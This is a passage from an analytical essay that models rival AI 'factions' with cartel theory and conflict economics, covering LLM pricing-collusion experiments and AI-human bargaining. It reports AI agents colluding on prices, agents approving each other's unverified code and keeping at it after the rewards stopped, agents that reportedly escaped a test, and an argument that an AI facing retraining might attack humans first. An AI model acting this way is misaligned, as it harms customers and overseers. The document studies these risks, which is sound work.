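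A member that expects to go on selling next to the others has more to lose. Its *discount factor*, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values next period's gains against today's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 now. Let M be the cartel's joint profit per period and n the number of members, and suppose that after any cheating everyone charges 20 forever, so that nobody earns anything again. A loyal member receives its share in every period:

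M/n + δ × M/n + δ² × M/n + … = (M/n) / (1 − δ).

A cheat receives almost M once and nothing afterward. Loyalty is therefore at least as good when

(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two members need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95. Larger cartels are harder to hold together because each member has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by taking everyone else's. M cancels out, so it is no harder to sustain a cartel in a richer market.

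A period in this formula is the time a cheat has before the others respond. If prices changed once a year, a faction that valued next year's profit at half of this year's would be just patient enough for a cartel of two. If its rivals could respond within a month, its discount factor per period would be about 0.94, enough for a cartel of 17. AI systems that reprice every few seconds could sustain cartels even if they cared very little about the distant future.

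Anything that might end a cartel makes it harder to sustain. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each period that the rivalry ends, perhaps because one faction expects to defeat the other. A discount factor of 0.9 then works like 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is enough to sustain a cartel of three members but not four. A market that shrinks by a fifth each period has the same effect. If human customers were steadily running out of money, the factions that sold to them would have less future profit to protect and more reason to undercut one another now.

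Factions might also have harsher punishments than a price war. If the others could make a cheat lose L in every period, for instance by jamming its network, the condition would become

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) × M / (M + L).

When L equals M, five members need a discount factor of only 0.4. But the threat of sabotage works only if a potential cheat believes it, and carrying it out also hurts the punisher.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a cartel. If every member expects the others to charge 20, none has a reason to charge more, however patient it is. The members need some way to settle on 60 together and to notice when one of them departs from it.

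### Secret discounts

The economist George Stigler's 1964 paper *A Theory of Oligopoly* centers on the second problem. Rivals can see a posted price, but they can't see a private discount to one large customer, so they have to infer it from the business they lose. A clinic chain that stops buying from faction A might have had a secret offer from faction B, or it might have fewer patients this month. Stigler thought collusion would be easiest to police where public authorities open sealed bids and announce who bid what, because this exposes any cheating at once. Silicon Valley's no-poach agreements were easy to police for a similar reason, since a recruiter who broke them had to contact the other firm's own employee.

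Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put the chance of detection into a model with two sellers. If a rival notices cheating with probability ρ, and the two would otherwise split the cartel's profit equally, their result gives

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ).

When rivals always notice cheating, the sellers need the same 0.5 as before. They need 0.67 when rivals notice it half the time, and 0.91 when rivals notice it one time in ten. The formula exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a cheat that took every patient would be hard to miss, and one that discounts to a few customers gains less. Factions that sold mostly at posted online prices could watch one another's prices all day, so secret discounts would probably protect human customers less than they have in the past.

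### High prices without a cartel

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because collusion depends on the fear of retaliation. A seller might charge too much because it misjudges demand, or because it follows a rule of thumb such as doubling its costs. Two such sellers would look like a cartel to their customers, but neither would retaliate if a smarter rival undercut them.

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that pricing software that colludes without human involvement does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, and suggests a way to make it unlawful. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, build on his work and insist that punishment is what distinguishes a cartel. They point out that a cartel held together by punishment calls for a different remedy from two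 sellers who set high prices by mistake. For customers choosing among AI factions, the difference matters most when a new seller arrives. The new seller could quickly end high prices that come from mistakes, but a cartel might frighten it into joining.

### From learning programs to language models

Most of the experiments use a game from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and three other economists. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, which cost them 1 per unit, and both set a price in every round. A seller that charges more than its rival loses many of its buyers but not all, so competition brings prices down to about 1.47 rather than 1. Two sellers that maximized their joint profit would charge about 1.92.

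Calvano and colleagues had simple programs play the game using *Q-learning*. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had been in each situation, tried prices at random at first, and gradually settled on the most profitable ones. The programs arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. When Tran and Yu repeated the experiment and forced one program to undercut for a single round, its rival responded in the next round with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the undercutting lost money, so these programs did collude in the strict sense.

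These programs also needed huge amounts of practice, and they learned to collude with one particular partner. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites research in which they stopped colluding when they met a new rival.

Language models can price above the competitive level without practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave the same pricing decisions to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model received its costs, the last 100 rounds and its own notes, with instructions that made long-run profit its top priority and didn't mention collusion. The researchers tested two wordings of the instructions, each in 21 markets of 300 rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. They were higher with the wording that warned against undermining profitability, and some passed the monopoly price. The other wording mentioned that undercutting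 a competitor usually sells more.

Fish and colleagues also restarted some markets from an earlier point after adding concerns about price wars to GPT-4's notes. The model then charged more than it had the first time, which suggests that expecting retaliation helped keep prices up.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the wording that warned against undermining profitability, 76 percent of the runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the wording that mentioned undercutting, 29 percent ended above the competitive price. *Position*, a paper that calls for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, reports tacit collusion with a model of only 7 billion parameters, so collusion does not require a capable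 model.

### Two, three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested how collusion changes with the number and type of sellers. Their agents were copies of an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran ten markets for each set-up. Each market lasted up to 1,000 rounds but ended early if all prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

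They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), which uses the same game, gives 1.37 for three sellers, and the same demand formula gives about 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last column of the table uses these figures.

| Sellers | Average price | Above two-seller competitive price | Competitive price for this number | Above that price |
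|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers did better for themselves than two, and their price of 2.00 maximizes their joint profit. Four took more than twice as long as three to settle, and five never settled within 1,000 rounds. The figure for five is the average of the lowest prices in the final round. By the adjusted column, even the five sellers charged about 15 percent too much.

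The five sellers seem to have failed to collude because they had trouble arriving at a price together. Keppo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the agents' written reasoning, which became more defensive as the number of sellers grew. Impatience can't explain the failure, because the prompts gave every agent a discount factor of 0.95. Five sellers of identical products need only 0.8 to sustain a cartel, and sellers in this game need less, because a price cut attracts only some of a rival's buyers. If coordination was the problem, factions that could discuss prices openly might sustain larger cartels than these agents did.

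Some differences between two sellers also lowered prices. When one agent cared only about the current round, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.62. When one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, the average fell to 1.58, a drop that the detection formula predicts. A difference in model size hardly affected the price. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 1.78, but took more than twice as long as two equal models. The larger one settled on a high price early, and the smaller one later followed it.

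Keppo and colleagues present collusion as fragile, but their own follow-up with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was less reassuring. Two patient agents charged 2.31. Differences between the agents still lowered prices, to an average of 2.00 when one was patient and the other impatient, and to 2.09 when they had unequal data. But all three prices were above the 1.92 that a perfect cartel would have charged.

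A price above 1.92 reduces the sellers' profit, so GPT-5-mini was probably misjudging the market as well as avoiding competition. Two of its impatient agents erred the other way, charging 1.05, barely more than their costs. A pilot by Cahyono with a more recent model, GPT-6-Luna, found similar overpricing. Three of five markets settled in a range around the monopoly price and the other two stayed above it. When Cahyono replaced one seller in each of the three settled markets with a fresh copy, the newcomer opened near the highest price allowed, which raised prices.

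### Forcing an agent to cheat

Tran and Yu tested directly whether agents punish price cuts. They copied a running market, made one agent cut its price for a single round in the copy, and compared its rival's prices in the two versions. For example, if both sellers charged 1.81 and one was made to cut its price to 1.63, a rival that matched the cut would charge 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original. A rival that maximizes only its current profit would also lower its price, by roughly a third of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

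Nine language-model agents played the pricing game with prompts but no further training. Only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cheating, matching a 10 percent price cut in full. However, it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several other models charged high prices without responding to the cheating. Some of their prices also moved when Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by ten, so these agents were reacting to the size of the numbers rather than to the market.

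What the agents wrote was a poor guide to what they did. Some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in as many as 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated. The statistical evidence in the GPT-4 experiment is also weaker than it looked. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and read this as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that considered only the current round and so had no reason to punish anyone. The experiment with altered notes doesn't depend on this pattern, but it shows that GPT-4 treated a price war as a risk, even though its rival might never have started one.

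Tran and Yu then trained small models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters, by rewarding them for profit. The results depended on whom the models trained with:

- Against copies of themselves, the models learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one and ignored what the other seller did.
- Against a rival that copied their last price, they learned to keep prices high. Two such models together earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but neither punished cheating, so undercutting would have paid.
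- Against a rival that often cheated, they learned to match its price cuts. Two such models also earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, and in four of nine training runs a 10 percent cut lost money for the cheat.

Customers could not tell from prices which models punished cheating and which kept prices high only to avoid punishment, since both usually charged twice their cost. The difference would appear only when someone cheated. Even against the models that punished, a price cut of up to 5 percent was still profitable. None of the trained language models learned without help to start the costly price war that would have deterred the cheating rival, because they hardly ever tried one.

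Tran and Yu warn that these findings do not prove that language-model agents cannot collude. They tested sudden price cuts that lasted one round, so they could have missed an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. The one prompted agent that did punish was also among the most capable they tested in the pricing game, though they can't tell whether its ability or its notes led it to punish.

### Bringing prices back down

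Garra tried three ways to lower the prices of the DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, with seven runs for each. The table gives the results for the wording that had produced high prices.

| Treatment | Average price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Deductions from profit for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 |

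The deductions were larger the further prices were above the competitive level and the longer they stayed there. The agents saw only lower profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they recognized a regulator.

The third seller set its price at random around 1.47 and wasn't trying to undercut anyone, but prices still fell below the competitive level. Part of the drop came from ordinary competition with an extra seller, but it also mattered that nobody could threaten or persuade this seller into charging more. A human firm, or an AI system that people controlled, might similarly lower prices for the customers of colluding factions if it could offer something nearly as good.

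When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, two patient agents dropped their price from 2.31 to 1.04. Such an instruction is useful to a company that controls its own agents' prompts. It would not help against a faction that pursues its own goals and takes no instructions from its customers, and deductions from profit require someone with the power to collect them.

### When sellers can talk

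The sellers in these pricing games could communicate only through their prices. Real factions could send messages, which might help them settle on a price. In the forum post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded over eight rounds and could exchange messages. All the models tested used the messages to agree on price floors.

Talk has had less effect in other experiments. Cahyono ran a similar market with five buyers and five sellers, gave the sellers a private chat, and had a simulated boss press them for higher margins. The sellers asked identical prices in all five sessions, but trades ended well above the competitive price of $90 in only one, at about $97. When Tran and Yu let traders in a simulated asset market send one message per period, 79 to 84 percent of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader punished cheats or threatened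 to. Sellers can use messages to settle on a price to aim for, but if cheating has no consequences, a seller can make an agreement and break it at once, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its $2.15 floor.

Collusion can also continue after the rewards for it stop. In Cahyono's main experiment, two agents checked each other's code under a rule they could not satisfy, because the evidence it required was too long to send. The rewards favored approving the work anyway, and many pairs began to do so. After Cahyono told them that the rewards had stopped, they still approved each other's work in 56, 100 or 97 percent of rounds, depending on the model. They stopped when Cahyono erased their memories. When Cahyono instead kept the rewards and replaced one agent with a different model, the pair began to collude again in 69 of 90 runs.

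In the cartel formula, a member leaves as soon as staying is no longer more profitable than leaving. But these agents seem to have treated their past behavior as a reason to continue. If factions did the same, replacing one of the colluding systems, or removing the profit that first led them to collude, might not be enough to restore competition.

### Shared weights, readable code and unlike designs

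Several firms may run copies of the same model, and these copies might collude without any threat of punishment. If a seller knows that its rival reasons exactly as it does, it can expect that if it undercuts, the rival will too. Cheating then brings no extra buyers, so the discount factor no longer matters. The argument weakens when the copies have different instructions or see different data.

Training against copies did not produce this reasoning in Tran and Yu's small models, which settled near the competitive price. Two copies colluded and punished price cuts only when earlier training had taught them to match such cuts. A firm that sold a model trained that way to many competitors might create a cartel without meaning to.

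AI systems could also show one another their code. A human cartel member can only promise to charge 60, but rivals could read a program and verify that it will charge 60 as long as they do. They would then not have to wait for cheating and punish it afterward. However, today's AI systems are mostly not readable code, and Keppo and colleagues note that even the best methods cannot fully explain how a language model turns its inputs into a decision. A faction could also show its rivals one program and run another.

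Collusion was harder between AI agents with different designs in at least one experiment. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the two never settled on a price, and the average price stayed 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. The language model kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program could not interpret this. Keppo and colleagues also cite field evidence from German gas stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins only when all local competitors used them.

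It's unclear how far this protection would extend to rival language models. They learn from much of the same text, including textbooks on cartels, and are more similar to each other than to an algorithm that uses a table of past profits. Cahyono's replacements came from different companies and still went along with the agents they joined.

### What the markets left out

The experiments show that systems much weaker than the factions in the hopeful argument can overcharge customers without being told to collude. They provide weaker evidence about how often such systems would use punishment to hold a cartel together. Most of the evidence that collusion is not easy, such as the trouble that five sellers had, comes from small models that could not talk to each other.

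The researchers also chose the agents' motives. The prompts told the agents to earn profit, and usually how much to care about the future. A faction might instead want market share, or to grow faster than its rival, and would then cheat sooner. Nobody knows what discount factor such a faction would have. One that expected its developer to replace it next year might care little about later profits, unless its successor shared its goals.

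The pricing games had two to five sellers and a single type of product, and a formula simulated the buyers. These buyers could not organize, complain to a regulator, or decide as a group to support the cheaper seller. The sellers also did not depend on them for labor or land, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether buyers of labor would collude as easily as sellers. Whether factions would join forces against humans outside a market is a different question, because it depends on what they could take as well as what they could charge.

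Most importantly, no agent in these experiments could break the rules. The software delivered the product, collected the payment and recorded every price. A seller could earn more only by changing its price, because it could not disable its rival, empty its rival's account or take buyers' money without supplying anything. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also supposed to stay inside a test, but they got out. A faction that can do such things may have less use for a cartel, because it can steal from its customers instead of overcharging them.

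## Trade and seizure where no one enforces property rights

The town with the spare grid connection, the workers and the landowners could all turn down an offer and keep what they owned. Rival bidders helped them only because of this. A faction that could take the connection after the town refused would have little reason to outbid anyone.

### Making and taking

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth divided the pursuit of self-interest into contract, which has the consent of the people affected, and war, which does not. Economists then concentrated on contract for most of a century, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict*, attribute to their discipline's emphasis on the gains from trade. Jack Hirshleifer, who worked to correct the neglect, complained in 1994 that economists had overlooked "the dark side of the force", by which he meant crime, war and politics.

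Models of conflict let people divide their effort between producing things and fighting over them. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict by how the efforts combine. Two farmers who each buy a tractor grow more food between them, but two armies that each buy a hundred tanks may end up where they began. To predict who wins, Skaperdas and Vaidya use a formula like the one for the two factions that fought over the port, with an added term for one side's advantage. If A spends x and B spends y,

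A's chance of winning = e × x / (e × x + (1 − e) × y),

where e is A's edge, a number between 0 and 1. When e is 0.5, the sides fight equally well and A's chance is its share of the spending. When e is 0.9, A wins nine times in ten if both spend the same.

For a prize worth 100, each side does best to spend e × (1 − e) × 100 if the other spends the same amount.

| A's edge | Each side spends | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
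|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98 | 0.01 |

Suppose a village is defending its harvest against a faction. As the faction's advantage grows, the village has less reason to resist, so the fighting dwindles and the village ends up with almost nothing. A peaceful border between a strong party and a weak one is therefore poor evidence that the terms are fair.

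*Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) concludes that, other things equal, an agent has less power the more its resources are worth in production, because an agent that produces little loses little output by arming. This is mildly encouraging for people, since a very productive AI faction would lose a lot of output by turning its machines to fighting. But other things probably wouldn't be equal, because the abilities that made the faction productive would also improve its weapons.

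In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) assume that seizing goods uses up no resources. In their "jungle", everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and anyone can take anything from anyone weaker. The strongest agent takes the goods it likes best, the next strongest takes its favorites from what remains, and so on. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the result is efficient, in the sense that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In one of their examples, merchants compete for a village's houses, and each ends up in the same house whether the richest merchant buys first or the strongest picks first.

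The weak get something in the jungle only because each agent can consume a limited amount. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without this limit, the strongest agent takes everything. If people ranked below the AI factions in strength, how much each faction wanted could matter more to them than how many factions there were. Ten factions that each wanted a fixed number of machines might leave plenty for people, while a single faction that always wanted more would leave nothing.

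### A ceiling on the price

Real seizures do cost something, and that cost is what gives unprotected people any bargaining strength. Suppose people produce something worth V = 100 to a faction, and no court or police force protects them. If the faction buys the output at a price p, it gains 100 − p. If it seizes the output, it destroys a share d of it, say 30 percent, and spends F = 20 on fighting. It then gains

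(1 − d) × V − F = 70 − 20 = 50.

Buying is at least as good as seizing when

The condition V − p ≥ (1 − d) × V − F simplifies to p ≤ dV + F = 30 + 20 = 50.

If courts protected the sellers, two factions that both valued the output at 100 would bid the price up to 100. Without courts, competition can still raise the price from the least people would accept, but only to 50. If people hold out for 60, a faction has a reason to seize the output with machines instead of buying it.

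| | Share destroyed (d) | Cost of fighting (F) | Gain from seizing | Highest safe price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Cheaper force | 30% | 5 | 65 | 35 |
| Cheaper and cleaner force | 5% | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| A rival helps to defend the people | 30% | 60 | 10 | 90 |

If everyone knows these numbers, nobody fights. People ask for 49, the faction pays, and an onlooker sees an ordinary sale at about half the competitive price. Fighting starts when people misjudge the faction, for instance by asking for 45 after better weapons have lowered the most it will pay to 35.

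The 30 percent figure for the share destroyed is an assumption. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study of 115 conflicts in which war cost countries a cumulative 13 percent of GDP over ten years, and 20 percent if it was a civil war. Those figures describe whole countries, and a faction robbing one town might destroy a much smaller share. The share should also depend on what people supply. A solar farm keeps working without its owner, but a surgeon's skill is hard to seize, and she may do poor work under threat.

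More valuable suppliers can charge more in total but keep a smaller share of the output's value, because the robber's gain grows with that value while the cost of fighting stays the same in this example. The most they can charge is a fraction d + F/V of the output's value, which is 50 percent when the output is worth 100 and 32 percent when it is worth 1,000.

The ceiling also assumes that the faction can buy the goods if it prefers to, but a losing bidder can't. If A buys the output at 50, B can respect the sale and get nothing, or attack and gain 50. B will attack however low the price was, unless fighting costs it at least 70.

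A therefore has reason to defend its supplier. If A guards the people well enough to raise B's cost of fighting from 20 to 70, B gains nothing by attacking. But A's guards are already in place, so A could seize the output for 20 or less. The people can charge A more than 50 only if B would defend them against A. If each faction guards them against the other, the price could return to 100 minus the cost of the guards. For example, a faction that spends 40 on guards will pay at most 60 for output worth 100 to it.

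All this concerns a single harvest. A faction that planned to come back every year might take a regular share instead of everything.

### When a higher price attracts fighters

In a model that Skaperdas and Vaidya adapt from earlier work, two groups share a country. Land yields oil, workers make either butter or guns, and the groups use the guns to contest land that neither securely owns. Each group spends a quarter of the value of the contested oil on guns, so if the world price of oil doubles, spending on guns doubles too. Over a certain range of prices, the country is worse off exporting oil than without foreign trade, because the extra spending on guns exceeds the gains from trade.

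Research on resource markets also links rising prices to violence. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite research on Colombia, where oil prices rose 137 percent between 1998 and 2005 and paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 14 percent in the average oil-producing municipality. By one estimate, rising mineral prices account for 14 to 24 percent of the average violence in African countries from 1997 to 2010.

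If rival factions bid up the price of land or electricity, the owners would benefit, but their property would also be worth more to any thief who could resell it. Labor is safer in these models because fighting takes workers, and higher wages make fighters more expensive. This protection would disappear if machines did the fighting.

### Buying and taking land in North America

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) uses the same kind of reasoning to explain when settlers bought land from Native Americans and when they took it. According to The American Conservative's summary, disputes were more likely to turn violent when fighting became easier, such as when one side had better weapons. Bargaining was more likely when it became easier, such as when other tribes recognized a tribe's claim to the land. In the example above, every 10 a faction has to spend on negotiating lowers the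 highest safe price by 10, so a clear title is worth something to a seller even if no court enforces it.

According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which draws on a New York Times column, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* dates the shift to about 1830.

Anderson and McChesney connect the change to the standing army the United States set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterward, soldiers did the fighting at taxpayers' expense, which lowered the cost F for settlers even if the country as a whole paid as much as before. A faction that could get someone else, such as a government that depended on it, to pay for its wars would have the same reason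 to stop buying.

Anderson's later book, which the Independent Institute reviewed, adds another motive, which was that a standing army needed someone to fight. Offering the land at a lower price would have done little to satisfy such an army.

A weakness of the count is that it treats every treaty as trade, even those a tribe signed because it expected to lose a war. In *The elasticity of force*, a master's-level study of the treaties' terms, Wood (1992) concludes that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid for land. This is the effect of the price ceiling. When F falls from 20 to 5, the price falls from 50 to 35, but the deal is still recorded as a purchase.

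A few decades of totals also can't separate the army's effect from other changes. The settler population was growing quickly, and Native nations had lost an ally. Britain had armed several of them and fought beside them in the War of 1812, but largely gave up that role afterward. By the reasoning above, losing a defender would have lowered the price of their land even if the American army had stayed the same size.

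### The nutmeg growers of Banda

In the early 1600s, the Banda Islands, a small group in what is now eastern Indonesia, seemed well placed to bargain with competing foreign buyers because they grew virtually all the world's nutmeg. From 1602 the Dutch East India Company persuaded some of the islands' leading men to sign treaties promising it the whole crop. The islanders kept selling to others, including Javanese merchants and the English East India Company, because the Dutch paid poorly and the islands depended on food that other traders brought.

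In 1609 Banda islanders ambushed and killed a Dutch admiral who had come to build a fort. The Dutch conquered the island of Ai in 1616. The people of Run, a neighboring island, pledged themselves to the English king, and a small English garrison helped hold it for nearly four years. The growers lost the English as defenders in 1619, when England and the Dutch Republic agreed to end the fighting between their companies and share the spice trade, with the English getting a third of Banda's trade.

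In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the Dutch company's governor-general, invaded the largest island with about 2,000 men, and the English did not stop him. Historians usually estimate that around 15,000 people lived on the islands before the invasion and perhaps 1,000 remained afterward. The others had died in the fighting, starved, fled, or been taken to Java as captives. The company divided the groves among Dutch planters, who used enslaved workers and had to sell their nutmeg to the company at prices it set.

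The conquest wasted little of what the company wanted, because the trees survived. Rivalry also gave the company a reason to conquer that the simple example leaves out, since every sack the islanders sold to the English reduced what the Dutch could charge in Europe. Suppose sole control of the output in the example would earn a faction an extra 60. Seizing the output would then bring in 110, more than the faction would gain if people gave it the output for nothing but kept the right to supply its rival, so no price, however low, could protect them. They could keep the peace only by promising not to sell to anyone else, and then the faction would have no competitor to outbid.

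Rival buyers sometimes trade with their suppliers without conquering them. Around Hudson Bay, competition between the English and the French raised fur prices for decades, and neither seized the hunters' land for its beavers. The few traders at coastal posts could hardly have conquered that territory, and they depended on hunters who knew the country and chose to trap. People who supply AI factions with skilled, willing work would resemble the hunters, while owners of mines, dam sites or data centers would be closer to the growers, unless someone defended them.

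### Small contracts as an alternative to attack

Humans and AIs can each seize from the other, because people own today's AI systems. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) bases its prisoner's dilemma on this fact, with each side choosing to attack or ignore the other. An attack disables the other side permanently. Humans could do this by shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. Each cell of the table lists the humans' payoff first and the AIs' second.

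| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one, so both sides attack and each get 1,000. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers.

One argument traces conflict between AIs and humans partly to property law. A company that owns an AI loses money whenever the system spends computing power on its own goals, so it has reason to delete or retrain even a slightly misaligned one, and the courts and police will back it. An AI that can foresee this has reason to strike first. It also has reason to attack people other than its owner, since it expects them to come to the owner's aid. Threatening the AI with legal penalties does little to deter it, because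 it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

In their view, a right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. Humans would gain nothing by honoring it, so the AIs would expect them to revoke it once it conflicted with human interests. A treaty against attacking would fail because the loser of a war would have no court left in which to sue the winner.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts and to sue for damage, which avoids that problem. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time, and either side could take a breach of such a small deal to court. In their game, each completed trade gives both sides 3, and they can trade again and again, but an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force.

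That calculation values a trade in the distant future the same as one today. If future trades are discounted, even endless trade can be worth less than attacking, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.99, it is worth 300, and attacking is the better choice. A factor of 0.9994 per trade is about 0.8 a year if the two sides trade daily, which many firms would meet, but if they trade once a year, almost nobody would be patient enough.

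Once trade is possible, peace is a stable outcome, but so is conflict, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack than to wait. Salib and Goldstein therefore see legal rights partly as a signal to AIs that humans understand the value of trade and mean to continue it.

Some evidence from human societies supports the link between trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Mohseni objects that AIs might eventually replace their human trading partners with machines, which none of these groups could have done.

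### Who would enforce the contracts

Contract rights depend on enforcement. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a buyer who takes delivery and refuses to pay gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by paying, because a court makes it pay and cover some legal costs. Without the court, the buyer would get 5 and the seller nothing.

For small trades, repeated dealing can partly replace a court. Suppose that each side gets 1 per period without trade, and that a cheated party never deals with the cheat again. An honest trader earns 3 every period, while a cheat earns 5 once and 1 from then on. Honesty is then at least as profitable as cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.5, the same threshold as for a cartel of two. But losing future trade doesn't deter a party that can seize everything, because it doesn't need its victim to deal with it again.

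In the simplest version of Thompson's model, a very capable AI wants zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can punish the theft, perhaps by cutting off the AI's electricity, or let it pass. The AI's best outcome is to steal and go unpunished, and its worst is to steal and be punished, so it buys when it expects punishment. Humans who consider only the current theft will punish it if doing so costs them less than the theft did. If a theft costs them 20 and punishing it costs 30, they let it pass, and the AI can keep taking 20 at a time. A government that wanted to deter the next theft might pay the 30 anyway, provided it was still strong enough to shut off the power.

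Salib and Goldstein reply to the claim that law would be irrelevant by pointing out that it mostly acts on individuals. Judges won't enforce an AI's contract, and companies won't give an obsolete system a bank account, unless the law requires it. This is persuasive about human behavior but explains less well why an AI would obey a judgment against it. That part of their argument depends on limits to AI power. They have in mind systems of roughly human ability, which would run a serious risk by going to war with humanity.

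They also show that the range of possible bargains depends on each side's strength. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40 percent from fighting, so each prefers any peaceful split that gives it more. If the AI instead has a 90 percent chance of winning, it can expect 72 percent from war and the humans 8 percent. Peace is still possible, but the humans' share must now lie between 8 and 28 percent.

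An AI that could be sure of winning without destroying anything would have no reason to leave humans anything. Salib and Goldstein think that only an extraordinarily powerful system could do this, partly because people facing defeat could ruin what it wanted to seize, as retreating armies burn their own crops. In the price formula, such a threat raises d. The threat works only if the AI believes that people would carry it out after they had lost.

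The game treats all AIs as one player. If there were two factions, A and B, then B could enforce contracts that otherwise have no enforcer. If B earned enough from trading with people, letting A destroy them would leave it worse off, and A would have to weigh B's resistance before attacking. The factions might also set up courts to settle their own disputes, but these would not necessarily hear complaints from humans.

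Rivalry could also undo the bargain. A's thousands of future trades with people are worth waiting for only if people will still be able to trade. If A suspects that B is about to seize what people own, waiting would leave A with nothing, so A does better to attack first, however much it was gaining from trade.

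## Leaving one AI system for a rival

A faction that planned to rob the same village every year would have reason to leave the villagers something. If the villagers could move to a rival's territory, the faction would also have to worry about losing them.

### Bandits who stay and people who move

In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, suppressed roving bandits but continually stole from his own subjects through heavy taxes. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asks why most of his subjects apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

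Olson argues that roving bandits who compete for the same victims leave them no reason to produce. A *stationary bandit*, who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, collects more by taking only part of what people make, because they then keep working. He also gains by paying for order and other public goods that raise their output. Olson likens him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. But the bandit still tries to collect as much as he can, even beyond his personal needs, because rulers also want armies, prestige and more territory.

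Suppose people would produce 100 units a year if nobody took anything, and their output falls by 1 unit for every percentage point a ruler takes.

| Share the ruler takes | Output | Ruler collects | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |

A ruler whose subjects can't leave does best by taking half.

*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) models towns that offer different combinations of taxes and services, such as schools and beaches, and people who move to the town that suits them best. An official who lets taxes rise above those of similar towns loses his job. Tiebout had American suburbs in mind, but people's ability to move can also restrain a bandit. If the people in the table could move to a ruler who took 20 percent, and moving cost them the equivalent of another 10 percent, their own ruler could take only 30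 percent before they left.

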